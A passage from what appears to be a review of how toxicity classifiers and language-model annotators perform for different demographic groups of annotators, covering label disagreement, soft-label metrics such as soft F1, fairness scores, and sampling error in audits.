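None of the studies found that classifiers clearly perform better for a gender when trained on that gender's labels. Lerner and colleagues conclude that training on a group's labels does not usually give the best performance for that group. Classifiers performed better for non-White annotators when trained on White annotators' labels, and for older annotators when trained on younger annotators' labels. Political groups did not consistently benefit from training on their own labels either.

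Race may be a partial exception, because the White-trained classifier improved predictions much more for White annotators than for non-White annotators. However, a better classifier also improves more on labels that are easier to predict, which could produce part of this pattern even if the groups' views did not differ.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether groups have distinct opinions. Most of the older dataset records what annotators thought the average American would say, so Lerner and colleagues trained and tested on those guesses throughout. People who disagree about fairness may still make similar guesses about the average American.

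Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, ran a related comparison with simulated human moderators in place of classifiers. They used the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, whose participants also said whether each comment should be removed. In each run, they drew a team of 20 participants. For each comment rated by anyone on the team, they picked one of its raters on the team at random and followed that person's decision. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed.

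Here, group membership mattered a great deal. As the share of men among the moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less protected than others until about 40% of the moderators were also lesbian, gay or bisexual. Black users had the smallest reduction in almost every pool that Black moderators did not dominate.

The size of the effect for women is surprising, since women wanted only slightly more comments removed than men (33% against 30%). One possible cause is that only about five people rated each comment. A woman who removes a comment may be one of the two or three women whose ratings define how toxic women find it. Unless a simulation keeps moderators' ratings separate from the ratings that define toxicity, female moderators will appear to protect women even if men and women hold identical views. The measure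 also does not penalise a pool for removing comments that a group considers harmless.

### Which groups language models agree with

Developers can now ask a large language model to label comments without training it on any annotator's answers. Its labels may still match those of some demographic groups better than others, even though nobody chose a group for it to imitate.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, compared ratings from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 annotations from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. They first averaged each group's ratings of a post and correlated the averages with the models' ratings. The only difference that held in all five datasets was that the correlation was lower for Black annotators than for White annotators. On POPQUORN's offensiveness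 ratings, for example, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 for Black annotators and 0.67 for White ones. The gender gap changed direction between datasets.

Some of the racial gap probably comes from averaging different numbers of ratings. About nine people rated each POPQUORN comment, so a White average combines roughly seven ratings and a Black average one or two. Averages of more ratings contain less noise and correlate better with any sensible prediction. If two annotators' ratings typically correlate at 0.3, a model that predicted individual Black and White annotators' ratings equally well would still score about 0.57 for White annotators when it scored 0.42 for Black ones. By this rough calculation, the difference in the number of ratings accounts for more than half of the gap.

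Alipour and colleagues also scored the models against individual annotations, and the gap nearly vanished. The odds of a match were 7% lower for Black annotators than for White annotators. If a model matched 60% of White annotators' labels, it would match about 58% of Black annotators' labels and about 56% of Asian annotators' labels. Demographics and differences between datasets together explained very little of the variation in agreement with the models. The researchers could explain considerably more when they added how divided annotators were on a post, how strict each annotator was, and how closely each annotator agreed with their own group.

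They call these additional factors confounders, but strictness may be part of the unfairness. If a model performs worse for a group because that group is stricter, adjusting for strictness removes the difference that an audit should find. In this case, the gap between Black and White annotators grew slightly after the adjustment.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, used individual scoring throughout to compare three models from OpenAI, Meta and Google with annotators in four datasets. The estimated chance that a model agreed with an annotator was between 46% and 55% for every demographic group. The models agreed more often with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-White annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. On the Wikipedia data, they agreed more often with men.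 Disagreement among an item's annotators predicted a mismatch between model and annotator far better than any demographic trait did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern" when researchers use language models to annotate. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because individual scoring can make a real difference between divided groups look small. They also combined all non-White annotators into one category, which can hide a gap that affects only some of them.

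Occhipinti and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing distributions and keeping Asian and Black annotators separate. They tested 23 openly available models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy from 971 annotators. Most models were closest to White annotators, and all were closest to college-educated ones when the tasks were combined. Models without instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) had an average similarity 0.089 higher for White than for Black annotators, compared with 0.047 higher for models with it. The larger gap equals moving about a third of the model's predictions by one point on the five-point scale. The average difference between men and women was below 0.01. When the researchers equalised the number of annotators per group, the racial gaps shrank but mostly kept their direction.

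Newer models still perform differently across demographic groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a test of whether a language model can replace an annotator without reducing agreement. On the chatbot conversations in DICES-350, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B all passed when the annotators came from the whole pool. In separate tests for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma passed for every group. The other three models failed for Latinx annotators.

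This test is harder to pass for some groups than for others. Latine annotators were the most cohesive racial group in DICES-350 by alpha, so a model that departs from their shared view can reduce agreement more. In a group whose members rarely agree, a poor model may pass because agreement is already low. The failures therefore point to a real mismatch, but passing for the other groups does not show that the models represent them equally well.

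Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models with annotators in four moderation datasets and found that the models all differed most consistently from people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Their method compares patterns of uncertainty scores, so it does not show which comments the models judge differently. Outside moderation, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that language models' judgements of what is legally reasonable resemble those of older, White, male and more educated people. The differences on individual questions were often small but tended to be in the same direction.

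A model can also be used to predict a group's ratings instead of rating comments directly. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each comment, they compared the answers with annotations from at least 50 members of the group. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's annotations.

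That is useful when annotators are scarce, but it is a modest standard. On a comment that splits women 60 to 40, the average of four women's annotations is typically off by about 24 percentage points. Amin and colleagues also found that people could still do better than models at detecting how one group's reactions differ from another's, which a fairness audit has to measure.

### Intersections of traits

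Comparing one trait at a time can miss a large gap. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for White men and Black women but 70% accurate for White women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size. Its accuracy is 80% for men, women, Black people and White people, even though its error rate is three times as high for White women and Black men as for the other two groups.

An auditor can look for such gaps by combining traits, but the groups quickly become small. Lerner and colleagues combined gender, race, age and politics into 24 groups, 11 of which had fewer than 40 annotators. The smallest consisted of five non-White Republican women aged 38 or over. A classifier trained on everyone's annotations had a balanced accuracy of 44.7% for these women, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

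The researchers then combined the votes of nine classifiers, each trained on annotations from one group, such as women or Democrats. Each classifier's vote had the same weight, however many annotations its group had supplied. The vote was significantly more accurate than the single classifier for 9 of the 24 combinations and significantly less accurate for none. For the five women, balanced accuracy rose to 54.8%.

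The improvement may come from voting rather than better representation, since a vote among nine models usually makes fewer random errors than one model, and several of the largest groups improved too. A vote among nine classifiers trained on random subsets of the annotators would have been a fairer comparison.

Describing the annotator to a language model takes fewer resources, but it can make the model's ratings less similar to those of the group described. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to rate offensiveness as a Black person would, the similarity between the models' ratings and Black annotators' ratings fell by 0.074. For Black women, it fell by 0.087, the largest drop in the study. Black annotators did rate comments as more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction exaggerated this difference, raising the models' ratings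 by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet an instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

More detailed descriptions do not solve this. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five small models on the survey by Kumar and colleagues, using prompts with every combination of eight traits. Four of the models matched people's toxicity ratings best when the prompt named one to three traits, and none did best with all eight. Part of this advantage may be luck, because the best pair of traits is chosen from 28 possible pairs, while there is only one full set.

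### Disagreement within groups

Finer categories also do not guarantee agreement among their members. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.15 among LGBTQIA+ annotators, 0.06 among Black annotators and 0.21 among women. The researchers had recruited through professional networks for people in AI, so the annotators probably had more in common than most members of these communities.

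Black annotators agree so little that their majority vote may represent few of them well. Showing the spread of individual scores beside the group's score makes this visible and guards against treating one Black annotator's answer as the Black perspective.

### Missing and sensitive demographic data

Auditors often lack the data to make this comparison. The Wikipedia dataset does not record race. Lerner and colleagues left non-binary people out of their gender analysis because they had only 12 participations from them. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation* (2026) tests a model on a hate speech dataset with seven racial groups, but excludes Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators because their data were too sparse. An audit can therefore leave out the people whom a classifier is most likely to overlook.

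Targeted recruitment can fill some of these gaps. Amin and colleagues recruited 97 non-binary participants for a dataset that had covered only men and women. When annotators decline to state a trait, an auditor can at least score them as a separate group. Binns and colleagues instead excluded the Wikipedia annotators who gave no gender or chose "other". If people who withhold this information also judge comments differently, excluding them biases the result.

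Collecting more traits can put annotators' privacy at risk. Some of the most informative traits, such as religion and LGBTQ+ identity, are ones many people have good reason to keep private. Removing names gives little protection when only five annotators share a combination of traits, because someone who knows one of them may recognise the profile and learn how that person answered.

Binns and colleagues suggest grouping users by behaviour when demographic data are unavailable, for example by clustering people with similar views of offence. This requires no personal questions and may reveal divisions that don't follow demographic lines. But it cannot show whether the people a classifier fails are mostly women, or mostly Black, so a platform with a legal or moral duty to protect those groups would still need to ask users for demographic information.

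## Groups that the content is about, when the labels are disputed

Auditors also compare the groups that comments are about. To find out whether a classifier flags more harmless comments about Muslims than about Christians, they must decide which comments are harmless. Most use the annotators' majority vote, so if the majority misjudges comments about one group, the error rates will be biased too.

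### How the majority's bias reaches the error rates

Suppose most annotators consider 30 out of 100 comments about a group toxic. The group's members consider only 15 of those 30 toxic, perhaps because the other 15 contain a word that the group has reclaimed. The table compares a classifier that copies the majority's labels with one that copies the members' labels.

| Classifier | Reference label | True positive rate | False positive rate |
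|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority | Majority vote | 30/30 = 100% | 0/70 = 0% |
| Copies the majority | Members' labels | 15/15 = 100% | 15/85 = 18% |
| Copies the members | Majority vote | 15/30 = 50% | 0/70 = 0% |
| Copies the members | Members' labels | 15/15 = 100% | 0/85 = 0% |

In an audit against the majority vote, the first classifier would appear faultless and the second would appear to miss half of the abuse. A platform that chose the first classifier on this basis would remove 15 comments that the group considers harmless. The bias can also run the other way. If the members objected to all 30 comments and to 15 more, a classifier that reproduced the majority vote would miss a third of what they find toxic, but its measured true positive rate would still be 100%.

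The same thing happens with less perfect classifiers. Suppose one flags a share *t* of the comments that the majority considers toxic and a share *f* of the rest, and treats the disputed comments like the other toxic ones. By the members' standard, its false positive rate is

(15*t* + 70*f*)/85 = *f* + (15/85)(*t* − *f*).

If nobody disputes the labels of comments about a second group, and the classifier flags the same shares of those comments, its false positive rate for that group is *f*. The classifier then satisfies equalized odds when measured against the majority vote, but its false positive rates differ by 0.18(*t* − *f*) when measured against each group's own judgement. The difference is 12 percentage points if *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1. It grows as the classifier gets better at predicting the majority vote, because *t* − *f* grows. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label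 Noise* (2020) derives the general result that when label errors are biased against one group, a classifier that looks fair has unequal true error rates, and greater accuracy on the faulty labels makes them more unequal.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2019) introduced several measures of bias towards groups that a comment mentions. One is the chance that a random harmless comment mentioning the group gets a lower toxicity score than a random toxic comment that does not mention it. A low value means the classifier is likely to produce false positives for the group. The measures assume reliable test labels, and Borkan and colleagues warn that this assumption "doesn't hold in all use cases".

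They tried to limit its influence by testing on artificial comments with labels constructed to be reliable, and on nearly 2 million real comments with many annotators each. Extra annotators reduce random errors in a majority vote but cannot remove a bias that most of them share. In the example, asking a thousand people instead of ten would only make it more certain that the 15 disputed comments count as toxic.

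*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset in which a majority vote among just three annotators decides both the class of a post and which communities it targets. If only one annotator recognises a post as an attack on gay people, the post does not count towards the results for that community. Mathew and colleagues also left out 919 of the 20,148 posts because all three annotators had chosen different classes. An audit of these data therefore omits some of the posts for which the choice of reference label matters most.

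ModelCitizens has annotations from both members of the targeted groups and outsiders, so an auditor can use the members' labels as the reference. When Suvarna and colleagues did this, existing moderation tools, including OpenAI's Moderation API, were 63.6% accurate on average. That is poor, because about 40% of the posts are toxic, so a tool that never flagged anything would be about 60% accurate. They suggest that developers relied too heavily on outsiders' labels, but the tools may also be less accurate on machine-generated posts, whoever labels them. Comparing each tool's accuracy against members' and outsiders' labels would help to separate these explanations.

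Auditors who have no labels from the group can at least test how much their conclusions depend on the labels they have. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In one analysis, if White defendants really reoffended as often as the records show for Black defendants, the racial disparities would be larger than the observed ones in most of the scenarios considered. An auditor of a toxicity classifier could similarly change the labels of the most disputed comments and recompute the error rates. In the example, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 18%, depending on those labels.

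This research treats a biased label as an error. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), for instance, warns that label errors in the test data make a fairness audit unreliable. Whether a defendant reoffended is a matter of fact, even if the records are wrong. But the 15 disputed labels are errors only if the group's judgement takes priority over the majority's, and no statistical method can settle whether it should.

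### Scoring against soft labels

An auditor can avoid choosing a single answer for each comment by using soft labels as the reference. This requires a measure that compares the classifier's probabilities with the annotators' votes. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) propose a soft version of the F1 score. The ordinary F1 score for "toxic" is twice the number of comments that are both flagged and toxic, divided by the number flagged plus the number toxic. For the soft version, let *P*<sub>i</sub> be the share of annotators who chose a class for item *i*, and *Q*<sub>i</sub> the probability that the classifier gives it. Then

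soft F1 = 2 Σ min(*P*<sub>i</sub>, *Q*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ (*P*<sub>i</sub> + *Q*<sub>i</sub>).

The approach comes from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image may contain both land and water and so belong partly to each category. The minimum measures how much of this partial membership the classifier and the reference have in common. If the annotators are unanimous and the classifier outputs only 0s and 1s, soft F1 equals ordinary F1.

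Imagine three comments that 100%, 60% and 20% of annotators call toxic. A classifier that gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 has a soft F1 of 2 × 1.7/3.6 = 0.94. One that predicts the majority vote with certainty (1, 1 and 0) gets 2 × 1.6/3.8 = 0.84. Both would have a perfect ordinary F1 against the majority vote.

Treating the majority vote as the correct label can make a perfect model of human opinion look worse than a flawed one. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. They measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. An imaginary classifier whose confidence in each answer exactly equalled the share of people who chose it had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14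 for a real language model. The imaginary classifier was 100% accurate because it always picked the majority's answer, but its confidence averaged only about 75% because people disagreed.

Kurniawan and colleagues checked their measure with 18 practising lawyers, who made about 1,200 comparisons between the outputs of models that classify legal problems. Soft F1, computed over all classes together, was one of the two measures that best matched the lawyers' preferences. For one of the two language models tested, ordinary F1 hardly matched them. The lawyers judged which output was more accurate, so the results support soft F1 as a measure of performance but do not test it as a measure of fairness.

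Soft labels also depend on who the annotators are. The table shows how a classifier that copies the majority would score on the 100 comments with different reference labels, assuming that all outsiders share the majority's view and all members share the group's.

| Reference label | Share calling the 15 disputed comments toxic | F1 for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Treated as 100% | 1.00 |
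| Soft label, 10% of annotators are members | 90% | 0.97 |
| Soft label, 40% of annotators are members | 60% | 0.89 |
| Members' labels only | 0% | 0.67 |

When members of the group supply a tenth of the annotations, soft labels show very little of the problem. To give the group's judgement more influence, an auditor would have to recruit more members or weight their annotations more heavily, and either way the auditor must decide how much that judgement should count.

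### Combining many groups into one score

In a later paper, *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) build a fairness score from soft F1. For each group and class, they split the items into those that concern the group and the rest, compute soft F1 for each part, and divide the lower result by the higher. If soft F1 is 0.6 for posts that target a group and 0.8 for all other posts, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means equal performance. The ratio does not show which part did worse, so it falls as much when the classifier performs better on items that concern the group as when it performs worse on them.

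The F1 ratio can also fall below 1 when a classifier has the same error rates for every group, because F1 depends on how common a class is. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of offensive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, whomever they target. Its F1 is 0.84 for a group where half of the posts are offensive and 0.59 for one where a tenth are, which gives a ratio of 0.70 despite equalized odds. Posts that target minorities are probably offensive more often than other posts, so part of a low ratio may reflect this difference.

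Kurniawan and colleagues then combine the ratios for all groups using a weighted generalised mean:

*M*<sub>p</sub> = (Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> *s*<sub>g</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>,

where *s*<sub>g</sub> is the ratio for group *g*, and the weights *w*<sub>g</sub> add up to 1. They combine the results for the classes in the same way. The exponent *p* determines how much the lowest ratios count. For two equally weighted groups with ratios of 0.9 and 0.5, the result is:

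| Exponent *p* | −15 | −5 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. The score approaches the lowest ratio as *p* falls and the highest as *p* rises. Choosing *p* is therefore an ethical decision about how much priority the worst-served group should have.

A combined score can hide poor performance on one of many groups, even with a negative exponent. Mathew and colleagues combined AUCs for ten communities with *p* = −5, a value taken from a Kaggle competition run by Google. Their best model had a combined score of 0.81, but its AUC for posts about Asians was only about 0.7. The formula gives the same combined score for nine AUCs of 0.83 and one of 0.70. Auditors who report a combined score should also list the score for each group.

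### Does training on disagreement make a classifier fairer?

Kurniawan and colleagues used their score on two English datasets to test whether classifiers become fairer when trained on annotators' disagreement instead of majority votes.

The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains social media posts that three annotators each rated as offensive, not offensive or maybe offensive. The annotators also named the minorities that each post targets, and the researchers sorted these minorities into seven categories, such as race, gender and disability. A post belongs to a category if at least one annotator named a group in that category. This rule is looser than HateXplain's, which requires two out of three annotators.

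The other dataset, TAG, contains about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems by people who sought free help through the Australian charity Justice Connect. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers labelled each description, choosing one or more of 33 options, mostly areas of law such as criminal law. The lawyers' agreement was modest (an alpha of 0.454), but after manual checks and discussions with the charity, the researchers concluded that many of the disagreements were valid. The groups are the people seeking help, including seniors, people on low incomes and people at risk of homelessness, and a fair classifier should recognise each group's legal problems as reliably as anyone else's.

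The researchers trained two language models, RoBERTa (released in 2019) and the much larger OLMo 2 (2024), on majority votes and with four methods that preserve disagreement. Repeated labelling treats every annotation as a separate training example. Soft labelling and the Jensen–Shannon method both train the model on soft labels, but they measure the distance between prediction and target differently. The fourth method directly maximises soft F1.

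The table gives average results over three training runs, multiplied by 100. Performance is soft F1 over all classes, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from majority vote. The fairness scores use *p* = 1. All groups and classes have equal weight in SBIC, while the weights for the legal data reflect Justice Connect's priorities.

| Model | Training method | SBIC performance | SBIC fairness | Legal performance | Legal fairness |
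|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Majority vote | 75.3 | 45.7 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| OLMo 2 | Repeated labelling | 78.9* | 46.0 | 70.4* | 72.8* |
| OLMo 2 | Soft labelling | 78.3* | 46.3 | 69.0* | 72.2* |
| OLMo 2 | Jensen–Shannon | 78.6* | 44.2 | 66.3* | 68.9* |
| OLMo 2 | Maximising soft F1 | 79.6* | 42.6 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa | Majority vote | 77.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| RoBERTa | Repeated labelling | 78.7* | 41.9 | 71.5* | 72.8* |
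| RoBERTa | Soft labelling | 78.0 | 48.5 | 70.6* | 72.3* |
| RoBERTa | Jensen–Shannon | 78.1 | 43.1 | 70.7* | 71.1* |
| RoBERTa | Maximising soft F1 | 79.1* | 39.2* | 66.9 | 70.4 |

On the legal data, all four methods of preserving disagreement improved both performance and fairness, and all the gains were significant except those from maximising soft F1. Repeated labelling with OLMo 2 increased fairness the most, from 62.3 to 72.8. RoBERTa reached the same score from a higher starting point. On SBIC, only one of the eight differences in fairness was significant, and it was a decrease.

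The researchers describe the significant differences as "huge" in practical terms, but they calculate effect sizes relative to the variation between training runs. Three runs on the same data usually give similar results, so even a small improvement can have a huge effect size without mattering much to the people seeking help.

Some groups are also very small. The legal test data include 29 texts from people who identified as LGBTQ+ and only 8 from people who said they did not. If no lawyer chose an area of law for any of those 8 texts, soft F1 for that area is 0, and so is the ratio. If no lawyer chose it for the other 29 texts either, the researchers' definition sets the ratio to 1, meaning perfect fairness. These cases depend on the test texts, not on the classifier, so they cannot explain why fairness improved, but they make the scores of 62.3 and 72.8 hard to interpret.

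### When the worst-served groups come first

The results above depend on one choice of weights and exponents, so Kurniawan and colleagues also tried 10,000 random combinations of these for groups and for classes, with *p* between −15 and 15. For most pairings of model and method on SBIC, in over 70% of the combinations, training on majority votes was not significantly fairer. The methods that preserve disagreement were significantly fairer in up to about a quarter of the combinations.

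The 70% figure is somewhat inflated. In a third of the combinations, *p* was above 5, which gives most influence to the groups with the highest ratios. Majority-vote training was almost never significantly fairer in these combinations, but the researchers admit that such settings overestimate fairness and seem unused in practice. If the overall figure were 75%, leaving these combinations out would reduce it to about 63%.

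When *p* was below −5, the figure was only about 50%, so majority-vote training was significantly fairer in the other half. Kurniawan and colleagues call the two approaches "comparable" in this range and conclude that preserving disagreement offers no fairness benefit when the worst-served groups or classes have priority. The legal data followed a similar pattern. The researchers recommend that developers decide what fairness means for their application, express it as weights and exponents, and check whether the new training method improves the resulting score.

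### Whether minority annotations cause the improvement

To find out why fairness improved on the legal data, Kurniawan and colleagues varied the influence of minority annotations in soft labelling. They raised the number of votes for each class to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. If five annotators split four to one, the minority's share of the soft label is 0.06 at *τ* = 0.5, 0.20 at *τ* = 1 and 0.33 at *τ* = 2. Very low temperatures reproduce the majority vote, and very high ones give equal weight to every class that anyone chose.

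Fairness was low at low temperatures, peaked at *τ* = 1 and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from minority annotations. They suggest, but did not test, that lawyers with rare specialisations may more often be in the minority and that certain groups of clients may need those specialisations more.

Performance also peaked at *τ* = 1. The researchers computed all the test labels at *τ* = 1, so training at that temperature matches them most closely. A simpler interpretation is therefore that minority annotations may have helped mainly by making the classifier better at predicting the test labels, with fairness improving as a by-product. The levelling-off at higher temperatures does not rule this out, because a ratio between groups can stay the same while performance falls for both.

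### Limits of the comparison

Kurniawan and colleagues believe their study is the first systematic analysis of how preserving disagreement affects fairness. A master's thesis, *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning* (van Raalte, 2024), had already made a related comparison for groups of annotators. Van Raalte trained neural networks on soft labels and on majority votes from a hate speech dataset with 7,912 annotators. He divided the share of posts a model flagged by the share each group's annotators had called hateful. For Black, Asian and Latin annotators, this ratio was below 0.8 with majority votes, and soft labels moved it closer to 1. But it rose to 1.25 for young men, so the model flagged too much by their standards. True positive rates rose for every group while accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, so the model may simply have flagged more posts.

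Kurniawan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else can fully replicate their legal results, because the texts are confidential. They have published the reference labels and the models' predictions, so others can recalculate the scores but not retrain the models. They also used only English data, although they expect the findings to hold in other languages.

Most importantly, they concede that scoring against soft labels may favour models trained on soft labels. They reply that majority-vote training beat many of the alternatives under the same kind of scoring in their earlier work. Soft scoring therefore does not guarantee a win for the alternatives, but it could still give them an advantage. On the legal data in the earlier work, repeated and soft labelling with LLaMA 3, a model of similar size to OLMo 2, clearly outperformed majority-vote training on the soft measures but not on ordinary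 F1. The fairness study reports no scores against majority votes, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 62.3 to 72.8 depends on the choice of reference label.

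## How much of a measured gap is sampling error

Every audit uses a sample of annotators and a sample of items, and different samples would give different accuracies. Groups will therefore appear to differ even when a classifier is equally accurate for all of them.

### Spread that comes from sampling alone

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 0.70 for each of ten groups, and an auditor has 50 independent annotations from each group. The variance of a group's measured accuracy is 0.70 × 0.30/50 = 0.0042. Even though the true accuracies are equal, the measured ones will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.06 across the ten groups and a gap of about 20 percentage points between the best and worst. The auditor therefore can't tell whether a standard deviation of 0.06 reflects real differences without knowing how much data each group has.

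Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the general rule:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

The last term is never negative, so the measured variance is too high on average. They found the same upward bias in all six measures of spread they examined, including the difference between the best and worst groups. The bias grows when an auditor divides the same data into more groups. If the 500 annotations in the example came from 20 groups instead of ten, sampling alone would produce a deviation of about 0.09. A classifier could look more unfair by language than by age just because there are more language groups than age groups.

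This bias appears when a measure squares the differences between groups, ignores their sign or picks out the extremes. The signed gap between two groups that the auditor chose in advance does not have it, because sampling error is as likely to shrink that gap as to widen it.

### Subtracting the sampling error

Lum and colleagues correct the measured variance by subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance, a method that dates from 1954. Suppose the ten groups show a standard deviation of 0.08, which is a variance of 0.0064. Subtracting the estimated sampling variance of 0.0042 leaves 0.0022, or a standard deviation of 0.047. Even this remaining variation could be due to chance, since sampling alone would produce a measured standard deviation of 0.08 or more about one time in eight.

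When the subtraction gives a negative number, they replace it with 0. This brings back some upward bias, because it raises the lowest estimates without lowering the highest. They also estimate a group's sampling variance as *Y*(1 − *Y*)/*n*, where *Y* is its measured accuracy and *n* its number of observations. If a group has only five annotations and the classifier happens to get them all right, the formula gives a variance of 0, as if the group's accuracy were known exactly.

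Auditors often use a bootstrap to get an interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. For measures of spread, the usual method fails because each draw adds a second round of sampling error to the error already in the data. Lum and colleagues show that this almost doubles a group's sampling variance, from *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* to

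2*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* − *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n*²,

where *μ* is the true accuracy. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the larger amount from each bootstrap result. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true variance in their simulations, which divided 5,000 people into 100 groups.

| True accuracies | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
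| All 0.8 | All 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 0.8 | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. For a classifier that predicts income from census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero in both cases.

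These calculations assume fixed group sizes and independent observations. That is reasonable for census records, where each person appears once, but annotators usually label many items.

### Why annotations are not independent

The nine Asian women in DICES-350 supplied 350 annotations each, or 3,150 in total. Suppose a classifier matches people like them 70% of the time on average, but its true accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the annotations were independent, the standard error of the group's accuracy would be 0.8 points. With only nine people, it is about 3.4 points:

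√(0.01/9 + 0.20/3,150) = 0.034.

The first term is the variation between people, and the second is everything else. Collecting more conversations would shrink only the second term, which is already tiny.

Items create another dependence. A classifier that gives one output per comment tends to be right or wrong for many of the comment's annotators at once. If two groups judge different comments, one group may have received harder ones. If they judge the same comments, a hard set lowers both accuracies together and adds little to the gap. The expected measured variance is then

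true variance + average sampling variance − average covariance between groups.

The correction by Lum and colleagues subtracts too little if the standard errors ignore repeated annotators, and too much if the groups share items.

### Resampling annotators and items

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a method that allows for both kinds of dependence. The auditor arranges the data in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item, then draws rows and columns separately, with replacement. The new dataset consists of the annotations where the drawn rows and columns meet. If the draw includes an annotator twice and an item three times, that person's annotation of the item counts six times. To study a gap between groups, the auditor can draw annotators within each group and use the same drawn items for both.

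Owen's formulas show how much this matters. Let *σ*<sub>A</sub>², *σ*<sub>B</sub>² and *σ*<sub>E</sub>² be the variances due to annotators, items and everything else. Let *ν*<sub>A</sub> be the number of annotations by the same annotator, averaged over all annotations, and *ν*<sub>B</sub> the corresponding average for annotations of the same item. The example uses the Wikipedia toxicity data, which has ten annotations per comment and about 371 per annotator. It assumes *σ*<sub>A</sub>² = 0.01, *σ*<sub>B</sub>² = 0.05 and *σ*<sub>E</sub>² = 0.15.

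| | Variance of the average, times the number of annotations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True value | *ν*<sub>A</sub>*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *ν*<sub>B</sub>*σ*<sub>B</sub>² + *σ*<sub>E</sub>² | 4.36 |
| Resampling single annotations | about *σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>² + *σ*<sub>E</sub>² | 0.21 |
| Resampling annotators and items | about (*ν*<sub>A</sub> + 2)*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + (*ν*<sub>B</sub> + 2)*σ*<sub>B</sub>² + 3*σ*<sub>E</sub>² | 4.78 |

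Resampling single annotations gives a standard error less than a quarter of its true size, while resampling both annotators and items gives one about 5% too large. The two-way method is less accurate when annotators and items have little effect. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) puts its variance estimate at about three times the true value when they have none. No bootstrap is exact for this kind of data, and Owen considers a slightly wide interval acceptable.

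Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how ignoring who the annotators are affects the estimated number of annotations needed to compare two models. They simulated one model that reproduced people's ratings and a worse one with 20% of its ratings altered at random, then counted how many annotations were needed to tell them apart by accuracy. On DICES-350, 25,000 were enough when they drew new annotators for each conversation, but 50,000 were too few when they kept the same annotators across conversations. In the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, where the same people judged batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number needed from 1,000 to 5,000.

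They compared models and left demographic groups to future work, but the same dependence affects gaps between groups. Auditors may not be able to repeat the batch analysis on other data. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that none of the datasets it assesses includes batch identifiers.

### Multilevel models

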